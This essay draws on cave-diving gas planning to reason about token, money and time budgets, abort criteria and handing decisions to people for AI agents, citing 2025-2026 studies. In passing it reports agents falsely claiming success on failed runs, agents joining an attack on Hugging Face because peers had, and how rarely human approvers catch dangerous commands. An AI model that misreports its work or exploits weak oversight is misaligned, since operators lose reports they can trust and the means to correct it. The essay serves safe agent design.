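The second row is the thirds rule. The first row might describe a cave with water flowing out, where the current slows divers on the way in and carries them on the way out. Where water flows into the cave, *r* is above 1 and a third is too much to use on the way in. Frightened divers also breathe faster, which raises *r* even in still water.

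Under the rule of thirds, two divers sharing one supply have no spare gas for delays. If the way in took 20 minutes, the remaining 133 bar will last them exactly 20 minutes on the way out. If they spend five minutes looking for the guideline, they will run out of gas five minutes from the exit.

DAN's *Estimating Your Air Consumption* reserves the last third for "any delays or emergencies", such as sharing gas, getting lost or getting caught in fishing line. That reserve can cover a diver who gets lost with a working supply, but not a pair who lose one supply at the farthest point and then get lost. Potts and colleagues aim their warning about delays particularly at solo divers and pairs. A team of three has more gas to spare. If one diver loses everything at the turn point, the other two still have 267 bar between them, and all three need a total of 200 bar to exit.

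Divers who want gas for delays can set aside a share *s* of a tank, which changes the limit to (1 − *s*)/(1 + 2*r*). If they set aside a quarter and *r* = 1, they can use a quarter of the tank going in. Beginners with two cylinders keep back even more. NSS-CDS's *CDS November 2015 Standards* (2016) limits them to a third of a single cylinder or a sixth of a pair. If the cylinders are all the same size, these limits allow the same amount of gas, so the second cylinder gives a beginner a bigger reserve but no extra distance.

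The rule of thirds can fail even without a delay if the divers start with unequal supplies. In an example from The Scuba News, one diver starts with 210 bar and turns at 140, while the other starts with 180 and turns at 120. The first diver's hose bursts at the farthest point. Together they need 130 bar to get out, but only the second diver's 120 is left. They would have had enough if neither had used more than 60 bar, a third of the smaller supply, on the way in.

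When the tanks differ in size, divers have to compare volumes, because the same pressure means more gas in a bigger tank. xiSkiGuy, a member of the ScubaBoard forum, gives the example of a diver whose third is 70 cubic feet and a partner with much larger tanks. The partner may use only about 900 psi on the way in, although a third of the partner's own supply would be nearly 1,200 psi.

### The same calculation for an agent

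An agent has no partner to bring out, so the 2 disappears from the formula. Let *f* be the share of the budget it spends before it turns, *r* the cost of undoing or handing over the work as a proportion of what it has spent, and *s* the share kept for surprises. The work, the clean-up and the surprises must all fit within the budget:

*f* + *rf* + *s* ≤ 1, which means *f* ≤ (1 − *s*)/(1 + *r*).

With a budget of 1,000,000 tokens, *s* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.2, the agent should turn at 625,000 tokens. Clean-up will take about 125,000, which leaves 250,000 for surprises. If several agents share a budget, each needs a reserve that the others can't spend. Otherwise, one agent that overspends could use up the tokens the others need for clean-up.

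A diver has to carry the reserve, and a bigger tank adds weight and drag. An agent's budget is a number somebody chooses, and providers generally charge only for the tokens the agent uses, so the operator can estimate what the task will need and add the reserve on top. Taking the reserve out of an already tight budget would stop runs that were about to finish.

The larger difference is that how many tokens an agent needs for its way back depends on what it has changed. An agent that has used 600,000 tokens reading about possible suppliers may only need to write up its notes. One that has used 20,000 tokens changing prices in an online shop may have hundreds of orders to correct.

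### A fraction or a fixed amount?

Some divers have objected to proportional reserves for a similar reason. Kharon, another ScubaBoard member, points out that a third of an 80-cubic-foot tank is about 27 cubic feet, which should get two divers to the surface from 60 to 90 feet, and asks why someone with a 120-cubic-foot tank should keep 40. This is a good objection in open water, where the ascent takes the same amount of gas whatever the tank's size. It fails in a cave, because a diver who uses a third of a bigger tank gets further from the exit and needs more gas to get back.

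An agent's reserve should grow with its budget only if a bigger budget leaves it with more to clean up, which isn't the case in the supplier research. Suppose the handover note takes 20,000 tokens however long the search has been, and a margin of 50,000 is enough for surprises. The agent should then stop 70,000 tokens before the end of its budget. With 1,000,000 tokens, it can work until 930,000, whereas the fraction above would have stopped it at 625,000. With only 100,000 tokens, the fraction would hold back 37,500, which is too little, and the fixed reserve would stop the agent after 30,000. The fraction holds back too little for any budget below about 187,000 tokens, where the two rules agree, and more than the agent needs for any budget above that.

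Many tasks have both kinds of cost. If clean-up costs a fixed amount *a* plus *b* for each dollar spent so far, and the margin is *m*, an agent with budget *B* should turn when it has spent

(*B* − *a* − *m*)/(1 + *b*).

This gives us a turn point for the database migration in the first section, which had none. Suppose it costs 10 dollars to check the records and write a handover note, plus 10 cents to undo each dollar's worth of copying, and the company wants to keep 30 dollars for surprises. With a budget of 250 dollars, the agent should turn back when it has spent about 191. If it waits until it has spent 200, cleanup will cost 30 and leave only 20 for surprises.

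The budget needed for clean-up can also jump. Once the company's website starts writing new orders to the new database, the agent can't simply delete the copied records, because some orders exist nowhere else. A formula based on spending wouldn't account for this jump, since switching the website over may take a single command that uses little of the budget. Before a step like that, somebody has to estimate how much budget clean-up would need afterwards and check that the agent would have enough left. No reserve is large enough to undo an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

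The operator can often reduce the budget needed to undo an agent's changes by preparing before the run begins. If the operator makes a complete copy of the old database at the start, the agent can restore it in one step, using a roughly fixed amount of its budget, instead of making thousands of small corrections. But restoring the copy would also erase any changes customers had made since, so it becomes less useful the longer the run lasts.

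### Later steps cost more

A diver at a constant depth uses gas at a fairly steady rate, but an agent usually uses more tokens per step as a run goes on, because the harness sends the model the whole text so far at every step. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for this increase. If the first part of a run adds *g* tokens to the text and the rest takes *n* calls to the model, the rest uses an extra *n* × *g* tokens.

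Suppose the text an agent reads starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 with every call. The agent reads 850,000 tokens in its first 25 calls and 2,100,000 in the next 25, so halfway through a 50-call run it has used only 29% of its tokens. A ten-call clean-up would use 190,000 tokens at the start of the run but 1,190,000 after call 50. A reserve based on the average number of tokens per call would therefore be far too small for a late clean-up.

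Input made up 99% of the tokens in the coding runs that Ouyang and colleagues recorded with GPT-5.4. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count, but input can still account for most of the bill.

Handing the clean-up to a fresh run would use fewer tokens. In this example, the agent could spend one call of about 110,000 tokens writing a handover note. If the new run started with 15,000 tokens of text, its ten calls would read about 240,000, for a total of about 350,000. The saving depends on a complete note. If the note omits a table that the first run had half copied, nothing will prompt the second run to look for it.

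### Each supply needs its own turn point

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tokens a model uses from the external resources its actions commit, such as money, time and storage. It tests models on a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage, where holding more stock can raise sales but takes up space. Projecting from past spending was often as accurate as the models' own forecasts of money use, but the models usually forecast warehouse space better than a projection did. An operator may therefore need different forecasting methods for different resources.

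The turn points for the migration might look like this if it starts at 8 a.m. on Saturday and the company needs its database at 8 a.m. on Monday. All figures are invented.

| Supply | Limit | Clean-up | Margin | Turn point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million | 12 million | 12 million | 76 million |
| Context window | 200,000 tokens | 30,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Money | $250 | $29 | $30 | $191 |
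| Time | 48 hours | 9 hours | 6 hours | 5 p.m. on Sunday |

The agent should turn when it reaches the first of these limits, just as a team of divers turns when the first diver reaches their turn point. The supplies can run down separately. An agent that rents servers can spend money without using many tokens, and time passes even while the agent waits for an answer. If the operator is willing to add money halfway through, the agent only needs to reserve enough money to pause safely until someone replies. Nobody can add hours before Monday morning, so the time limit in the last row works like a climber's turnaround time.

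Without a turn point, the harness will stop the agent at whatever step it has reached when a supply runs out. In the migration, the agent may have copied a batch of records without logging that it did, so the next run will copy them again. It may have blocked changes to the old database while it worked, so customers can't update their addresses until someone notices. If it has moved the billing system to the new database but not the website, new orders will go to the old database and invoices will come from the new one. The company might spend more on sorting out the data than the cap saved.

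A spending cap therefore needs a second, lower limit. The agent stops taking on new work and starts cleaning up when it reaches the lower limit, and the harness ends the run at the cap. The agent should also be able to stop cleanly between batches, so that reaching the lower limit mid-batch doesn't matter much.

### How much the cost of one task varies

A margin has to allow for the same agent spending very different amounts on the same task. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, it used 30 times as many tokens. Costs also varied more on the more expensive problems.

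An operator who planned every run around the figure of 30 would set far too large a budget. Budgets based on the figure of two would be too small, because that figure comes from only four runs, and the gap between the lowest and highest usage can only widen as more runs are added.

Even a twofold spread in token use makes a large difference to a budget. Suppose four runs of one task finish after 200,000, 260,000, 310,000 and 400,000 tokens. If the budget is 400,000 and the agent must turn back after using 62.5% of it, the harness will stop three of the four runs at 250,000 tokens. To let all four finish with the same percentage in reserve, the operator needs a budget of 640,000, and most of it will usually go unused.

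Human estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Software experts had estimated how long each problem would take a developer. The models used more tokens on 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes than on the average problem rated at over an hour. They also used more tokens on problems that none of them solved than on problems they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, so the right reserve depends partly on the model.

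When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The more expensive runs involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A low cap would still lose some successes, because the most expensive runs succeeded about as often as the middling ones. Repeated edits to one file may be a better reason to stop a run than its cost.

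### The caps people use now

Some caps are so high that they only stop runs that have gone badly wrong. Ouyang and colleagues used two harnesses, OpenHands and DeepSeek Harness, and limited each run to two hours, 500 calls and 30 million tokens. A run ended when it reached any of these caps. In one of the harnesses, a typical GPT-5.4 run on a coding problem took 21 calls and about 245,000 tokens, so the token cap was roughly 120 times normal use. A cap that high prevents a ruinous bill, but it's no use as a turn point.

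Other caps apply to a person or a month. According to HoneyHive's *the tokenomics problem with coding agents*, Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months, then limited each employee to 1,500 dollars a month per coding tool. HoneyHive sells agent-monitoring software, so it has an interest in such stories. A monthly limit controls the company's total spending, but it applies regardless of what an agent is doing when the money runs out. For example, an employee who has spent 1,450 dollars by the 28th could start a migration that needs another 250.

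Lin and colleagues set much tighter caps in their tests, such as 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle, and counted any run that exceeded its cap as a failure. That is reasonable for a puzzle, where an unfinished attempt leaves nothing to clean up. A migration test should also record the state of the data when the agent stopped, because two unfinished runs may need very different amounts of cleanup.

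### Setting the reserve from past runs

An operator with records of past runs can replace most of these guesses with measurements. The simplest method is to set the limit at the most that any past run used. If the next run is like the previous *n*, the chance that it will use more than any of them did is 1 in *n* + 1. That is 20% with four past runs and 1% with 99.

Ouyang and colleagues used a more elaborate method on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks. They fitted statistical models to past runs to predict a low and a high cost for each new task, a range meant to contain 90% of outcomes. They then checked the range against tasks they had held back and widened it according to how far the results fell outside. The final range, predicted before a run started, contained the true cost 82% of the time. The agent's own 90% range did so only 52.7% of the time, partly because agents tend to underestimate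 costs.

The range from past runs was also about twice as wide, averaging roughly 750,000 tokens. When the forecast included what had happened so far in the run, the average width halved and the range contained the actual token use 91% of the time. This is a reason to recalculate the reserve during the run instead of fixing it at the start.

The range that should have held 90% of outcomes held only 82% on tasks that weren't used to fit the models, which is a warning about the simple method too. A hundred runs of one migration are a good guide to that migration but a much weaker guide to the next one. When Ouyang and colleagues tried their method on unfamiliar kinds of task, its errors in forecasting the remaining cost were 47% larger than the agent's own. After they added 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than the agent's. A company that changes its model or starts a new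 type of work should therefore expect to collect some new runs before it relies on the old reserve.

Records of ordinary runs have two gaps. If the harness cut a run off at 400,000 tokens, we know only that the task needed more than that, and leaving such runs out would make the task appear to need fewer tokens than it does. Most runs also either finish or get cut off, so the records contain few examples of an agent stopping partway and cleaning up, which is the work the reserve has to cover.

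A developer can remedy this by running the migration on a test copy, stopping the agent near the planned turn point, and measuring what it takes to restore the old database or hand the work to someone who can continue it. The number of these drills needed depends on what is at stake. Suppose running out of money halfway through the clean-up would do 100 times as much harm as stopping a good run early. The acceptable risk is then about 1% by the formula in the first section, so the developer would need about 100 drills and should set aside at least as much as the most expensive one cost.

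## When should an agent give up on a task?

A reserve sets the latest point at which an agent can stop and still clean up after itself. Many runs should end well before that, because the agent can no longer finish the task and is only spending more money. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work by typing commands, found that agents typically carried on after they could no longer succeed. These runs are hard to tell from slow ones that would have finished.

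### What a long run reveals

Suppose that 30 out of 100 runs will never finish, and that 90% of the other 70 finish within an hour. After an hour, 63 runs have finished and 37 are still going. Of those 37, 30 will never finish, so the chance that a remaining run will never finish has risen from 30% to 81%. The only evidence used here is elapsed time. A late summit time can likewise be a sign that a climber is in trouble.

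A one-hour limit would also stop seven runs that would have succeeded, which is a tenth of all such runs and 19% of the runs it stops. By the formula in the first section, the limit is worth having unless a false stop is more than about four times as bad as a missed stop.

The operator could also raise the limit to two hours. If 97% of the sound runs finish by then, the change would save about five more of them, but the 30 doomed runs would each use another hour. That is about six wasted hours for each extra run saved.

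This depends on what share of all runs are doomed. If only 5% are, about a third of the runs still going after an hour are doomed, and the limit would mostly stop runs that were about to succeed.

Elapsed time is informative here because the runs differed from the start. If every run instead had the same 1% chance of failing at each step of a 100-step task, 37% would succeed, and the time already spent would not be a reason to stop. If a failure ends the run at once, a run that reaches step 50 is as likely to fail at the next step as a new run is at its first, but it has only half the steps left, so its chance of success has risen to 61%. If failures stay hidden until the end, reaching step 50 gives no evidence about whether the run has failed, and its chance of success is still 37%.

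*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent's chance of failing stays roughly constant throughout a task. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a person would need for the task. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third that long. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on.

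Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual charts of success against task length can't establish that an agent's risk of failure per step declines during a task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half 10%. Although the risk on each task stays the same, the average risk starts at 5.5% and falls to about 2.2% among the runs that survive 20 steps, because most of the runs on the riskier tasks have failed by then.

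Running the same task twice gives better evidence. If each task has a constant risk of failure per minute, two runs should both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks twice as long. If the risk rises during a task, two runs should both succeed more often than a single run on the longer tasks. In the older of two sets of METR data, Zhao found signs of a rising risk for all five leading models. In the newer set, the signs disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. Even a clear result might only mean that longer tasks are disproportionately hard.

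An operator can set a time limit without settling this. The operator needs to know, for each hour, how many past runs were still going and how many of those eventually succeeded. The harness has to let some runs continue past the limit, because otherwise there would be no record of how often runs succeed after it.

### A hard task or a bad attempt?

A run can be bound to fail because the task is too hard for the agent, or because something has gone wrong in this attempt. Starting again helps only in the second case.

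Long runs are mostly a sign of hard tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that, for each of 19 coding agents, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones. But on tasks that only some of the agents solved, the successful runs were 10% longer than the failed ones.

Early signs of failure can be a poor guide to whether an attempt will succeed. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, examined 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents, including many repeated attempts at the same problems. They trained several programs to predict success from the first part of a run, using features such as repeated commands, error messages and the number of files opened. After 20,000 tokens, the programs could tell hard problems from easy ones slightly better than chance. But given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, they ranked the successful one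 higher only about half the time. A small language model trained for the purpose did no better.

Srinivasan and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a monitor had stopped the worse-looking half of the runs at 20,000 tokens and started those problems afresh, with a limit of 75,000 tokens across both attempts. Letting the runs continue solved about 5 to 8 percentage points more of the problems in all four combinations of model and harness. When the budget and the strictness of the monitor were also varied, letting the runs continue solved more problems with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 combinations.

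A restart uses many tokens, partly because the new attempt has to explore the code again. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system that raised the share of problems solved from 66.6% to 71.8% when it carried over edits from the abandoned attempt, compared with only 66.8% when it restarted from nothing. They also point out that if a monitor can only recognise that a task is hard, the operator might as well apply it before the run uses any tokens.

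Some attempts go wrong early, even on tasks the agent can do. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed runs on problems that the agent solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. It resumed the runs repeatedly from different steps to see how often they still succeeded. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run.

This is compatible with the early monitors' failure, because a fatal decision may look ordinary when the agent makes it. Resuming a run dozens of times is useful in an incident review but takes far too much computation for a live alarm. These results are a good reason not to stop a run early just because it looks bad, but they matter less for a limit that only unusually long runs reach.

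### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model whether it can still finish. Lin and colleagues tested this with five models on four kinds of task: the box-pushing puzzle, the simulated warehouse, questions that need several searches, and real software problems. Each model first worked without a budget limit. The researchers then went back through the recording and, at every turn before the last, asked the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could give a range or answer that finishing within the budget was impossible.

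In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated the effect of ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible":

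| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |

The rule lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. The token savings are surprisingly large given that the warning usually comes so late. One likely reason is that the rule needs only one "impossible" answer, and a model that calls an impossible task feasible at most turns may still get it right once, early on. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on the searches, which were too short to save much on. These figures exclude the tokens needed to ask the model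 at every turn whether the task is feasible.

Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 4 and Qwen3.5, have since superseded all five. They may be better at recognising when a task can't be done, but their better performance on the tasks doesn't establish this. Among the models tested, success at the tasks correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with judging whether they were feasible.

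Training may help more. Lin and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish the puzzle from 25.5% to about 90%. But on a different kind of task, the trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their score for estimating costs.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity may signal failure earlier than its behaviour does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the numbers inside a model as it finished writing each action. They trained a simple statistical formula, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the run would fail. Predictions from visible behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round and became useful around the third or fourth, by which time more than a third of the runs had already finished. The probes were as accurate in the first round as the behavioural predictions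 ever became.

The system could stop a run after any of its first six rounds. Ruan and colleagues started with a limit on false stops. If the operator wants to keep 90% of the runs that would succeed, the system searches for the combination of thresholds that saves the most tokens within that limit. It has to consider all six checks together because their mistakes can add up. If two checks each wrongly stop 2% of the runs that would succeed, together they stop 2% if they stop the same runs, but 4% if they stop different ones.

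With a target of keeping 90% of successes, the system saved 25% to 60% of all tokens, depending on the model and task. With a 95% target, it saved at most 45%. If the probes yielded no safe threshold, the system stopped nothing.

This is a sensible way to design a stopping rule, but the tests were small. The largest of the three models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were a crafting game and a simulated online shop. A company that rents a model from a provider also usually can't see the model's internal activity. A warning in the first round may reflect a hard task more than a bad attempt, which matters if the operator plans to try again but not if the only aim is to save tokens.

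The method also gives the number of successful test runs needed to support a promise about false stops. Suppose a developer tries a rule on *n* successful runs that were not used to design it, and it stops none of them. If the rule really let only 98% of successful runs finish, the chance of this result would be 0.98^*n*, which falls below 5% at 149 runs. For 99%, this takes 299 runs. These are minimums, because every false stop in the test raises the number needed.

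### Stopping too early

Agents can also stop before finishing a task and report that it is done. *Failure as a Process* found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at about the point where they could no longer recover. This is one argument for giving agents an accepted way to report failure.

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a stricter rule for finishing. Before the run, someone lists what the answer must contain. The agent may declare the task complete only if it links every required item to a successful tool result about the right subject and period. An ordinary program then recomputes the answer from those results. For the database migration, the agent might have to show the two record counts, and the program would check that they matched.

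In 66 trials that began with the work unfinished, agents under this rule never stopped with an unsupported claim of success, while agents under a more conventional controller did so 40 times. The stricter rule didn't prevent agents from finishing properly either. Including trials that began with the work finished, agents reached a supported answer in 97 of 132 trials under the rule, compared with 92 under the controller. The extra checking used about 4,700 tokens per run and cost about a quarter of a cent.

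A language model that read the whole record and judged whether the work was complete made more errors of both kinds. It accepted 18 of the 66 unfinished runs and did not accept 21 of 66 finished ones.

The tasks were invented questions about data, and the agents used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many real tasks don't have such a clear list of required items. The check also confirms only that the answer follows from the recorded results. If the migration agent counts records in the wrong table and the requirements don't name the right one, the numbers may still match.

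### Do agents get summit fever?

Summit fever, a climber's reluctance to turn back near the top, may come partly from the sunk-cost effect, which psychologists also study as "escalation of commitment". If agents are prone to this effect too, the case for setting their limits before the run is stronger.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic business exercise. Playing a finance executive, the model put $10 million into one of two company divisions. It was then told how that division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two. People typically give more to a failing division if they chose it themselves. The model gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the original choice, an average of $4.65 million compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made it.

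Discussion with another model changed the result. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one model was in charge and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. In another version, the model played an executive whose career, reputation and share options were tied to the failing division, and it gave that division 69% of the money on average.

The 99.2% figure needs independent checking. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share going to one division was 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, but 0.487 overall. Since the groups were almost the same size, the overall average should be about 0.73. They also ran no discussions in which somebody else had made the failing investment, so the pairs' own earlier choice may not have caused the high share. And an executive with share options in a division has a selfish reason to fund it, whatever the company has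 already spent. The attack on Hugging Face, which some agents joined because others had, is better evidence that peers can keep an agent on a bad course.

Newer tests of single models have had mixed results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, whether or not the instructions named the experiment. But each test involved a single decision about an imaginary project, which is not much like deciding whether to quit 900 steps into a real run.

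In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) gave agents a question, a small collection of documents and a record of ten earlier searches, presented as the agents' own. The searches followed a dead end in one version, while the other version had an equally long record unrelated to any answer. The agents could then make up to 12 more calls to their search tools.

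Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to change direction after the dead end than after the unrelated searches. The drop was 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3-Next had by far the largest drop, from 87% of runs after the unrelated searches to 23.5% after the dead end. The other models still changed direction in more than four fifths of runs after the dead end.

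Describing the dead-end work as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. This makes summit fever an unlikely explanation, since climbers with summit fever are attached to their own effort. A simpler explanation is that models tend to continue whatever pattern is already in their text. If so, giving a fresh agent the full notes from a failed run may lead it to repeat the same approach. A short list of what the first agent ruled out might work better, but this would need testing.

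### Five abort criteria

Time and spending are the easiest criteria for a harness to enforce. A third criterion is repeated failure, but it needs careful wording. *Failure as a Process* found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and a rule that stopped at the first error would have ended all of those runs. In 92% of successful runs, the agent responded to at least one error signal while recovery was still possible, compared with 37% of failed runs. The criterion should therefore be the same error after the same action, with no change of approach in between.

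A fourth criterion is a long stretch without new evidence, such as a new test result or a file the agent hadn't read before. This would catch an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, but the results from Srinivasan and colleagues suggest it would be a poor guide early in a run. Agents also sometimes need to reread a file before they can fix it.

The fifth reason to give up is a change in conditions, which may make continuing wrong even if the agent is making good progress. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it should refuse or ask a question. Some of the reasons for holding back appeared only during the run, such as a failed tool, conflicting evidence or a new risk. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

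Some agents that were asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one cancelled first, and only then found that there was no suitable seat. An agent should therefore check the conditions its plan depends on before each step that it can't undo. Stopping unnecessarily at that point usually causes only a delay.

| Criterion | Stop when | What false stops cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The run has lasted longer than 90% of past successful runs of the same kind | A tenth of the sound runs. In the example above, these made up 19% of the runs stopped. |
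| Spending | The agent reaches its turn point, or the model answers that it can't finish within the budget | The turn point loses runs that would have finished late. Acting on the model's answer cost 1.6 to 4.2 points of success in one set of tests. |
| Repeated failure | The same action has failed five times with the same error and the agent hasn't changed its approach | Runs in which a temporary fault, such as a network outage, was about to clear |
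| No new evidence | A set number of steps has produced no new fact, file or test result | Runs in which the agent was rereading before a fix or waiting for a slow tool. The cost is probably highest early in a run. |
| Changed conditions | Something the plan depends on is no longer true | A short delay if the agent can check and resume, or the whole attempt if it can't |

The numbers in the middle column are starting points, to be adjusted for each kind of task. The operator also needs to test the five criteria together, because their false stops can add up, as with Ruan's six checks. If each criterion stops 3% of sound runs, the full set could stop between 3% and 15%. A simple way to test the set is to apply it to logs of past successful runs and count how many it would have ended. If it would have ended none of 59 successful runs that were not used to set the limits, the operator can be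 95% confident that it would let at least 95% of successful runs on that kind of task finish.

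## When should an agent hand a decision to a person?

Cave divers have a convention that any diver may end any dive, at any time, for any reason. *We Are Outta Here*, an article from the diver-training agency TDI/SDI, traces the convention to north Florida's cave divers and suggests it has probably prevented more mishaps than anything else other divers borrowed from them. Nobody can check the claim about mishaps, because hardly anyone records a dive that ended early and safely.

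A diver who wants to leave gives one hand signal. Divernet's *Breaking the chain* (2019) says the rest of the team acknowledges the signal and complies at once, without asking questions. Nobody is supposed to criticise the diver afterwards. A single signal is quick to give and hard to misread. Divers can act on a vague feeling that something is wrong because they don't have to give a reason. Since everyone obeys the signal, the team's most cautious member sets the limit for everyone.

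The promise of no penalty is the hardest part to keep. In *Choosing Safety*, Shreeves recalls that early cave divers used social pressure to encourage caution, and might scold a partner who felt uneasy but didn't call off the dive. Shreeves also says that formal training had existed for more than twenty years before a certified cave diver died in a cave. That is hard to reconcile with Bozanic's count, in which about 5% of those who died between 1973 and 1987 had cave training.

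Social pressure often keeps people from stopping or speaking up. The Human Diver's *When 'I'm Fine' Isn't True* (2026) describes a couple, both fairly new to rebreathers, who joined more experienced friends at an unfamiliar site. The husband stopped twice to ask if his wife was all right. She said yes both times, although she was crying behind her mask, and soon afterwards she made an emergency ascent from 18 metres. The couple were used to calling off dives when they dived alone. The Human Diver also cites three studies of workplaces where anyone may formally halt unsafe work. Workers seldom used that right, because stopping could bring mockery, reassignment or a reputation as a troublemaker. Team members at Calimba also chose several times not to challenge their leader, much as Hall's clients deferred to him on Everest.

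The equivalent for an agent would be an always-available tool that pauses the run and asks a named person a question. The harness would block further changes until that person answers, and any other agents on the same job would have to pause too. OpenAI's agents had nothing like this during the attack on Hugging Face, and one agent's refusal didn't stop the others.

When a diver signals to end the dive, everyone goes home and there is nothing left to decide. An agent's request for a decision leaves the job unfinished, so the agent needs to explain the problem to the person who will decide what happens next. But the harness should pause the job as soon as the agent asks, and let the person judge afterward whether the reason was good.

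### Does training punish the question?

Training can penalise an agent for asking a person for help. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of ten tables holds the current prices. If training rewards only finished tasks and nobody is there to answer, asking is never rewarded, while a random guess succeeds one time in ten. Over thousands of attempts, the model learns to guess. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that most tests of agents have the same flaw, because they score a lucky guess as highly as a careful question.

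Some evidence suggests that this happens. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made their answers more accurate but made them worse at declining questions that had no answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions given only ordinary instruction training, and also attributed the problem to reasoning training. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained a small model on information-gathering tasks and rewarded it for the outcome. The model's rewards rose, but its choices about what to find out stagnated or got worse, partly because a good question goes unrewarded if the model fails to use the answer.

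Developers can directly reward a model for asking questions. Trinh's team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks with gaps hidden in the instructions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It earned a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The model got better at asking and at finishing tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. This approach needs tasks where the trainers know which questions are worth asking. Trinh's team knew because they had made the gaps.

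### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's next action is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, and *k* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*.

Suppose an agent is about to send a batch of refunds. The batch has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a wrong batch would lose the company $20,000, and a reviewer would catch the mistake 60% of the time. A review is then worth 0.5% × $20,000 × 0.6 = $60. If asking costs $5, the agent should ask, and it should still ask if the chance of a mistake were only 1 in 2,000.

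The loss should be what remains after any rollback. If the company could recall a wrong batch for $50, the review would be worth 15 cents and the agent should go ahead without asking. The cost of asking includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a more elaborate version for a weaker model that can pass its task to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success, and the calculation accounts for the option of asking later, when it may have more information. How well this works depends on how closely those estimates match the model's actual success rate. The tests were mostly simulations, so they don't show whether current models' estimates are good enough.

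### How closely do people read the requests?

The term *c* is the easiest to overlook because approving an action is easily mistaken for checking it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users weren't reading the requests.

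An experiment described in the second article is better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

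At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the refunds would be worth $13.60 rather than $60. At 5%, it would be worth $5, which is what it costs.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but notes that the automatic check still missed 11%.

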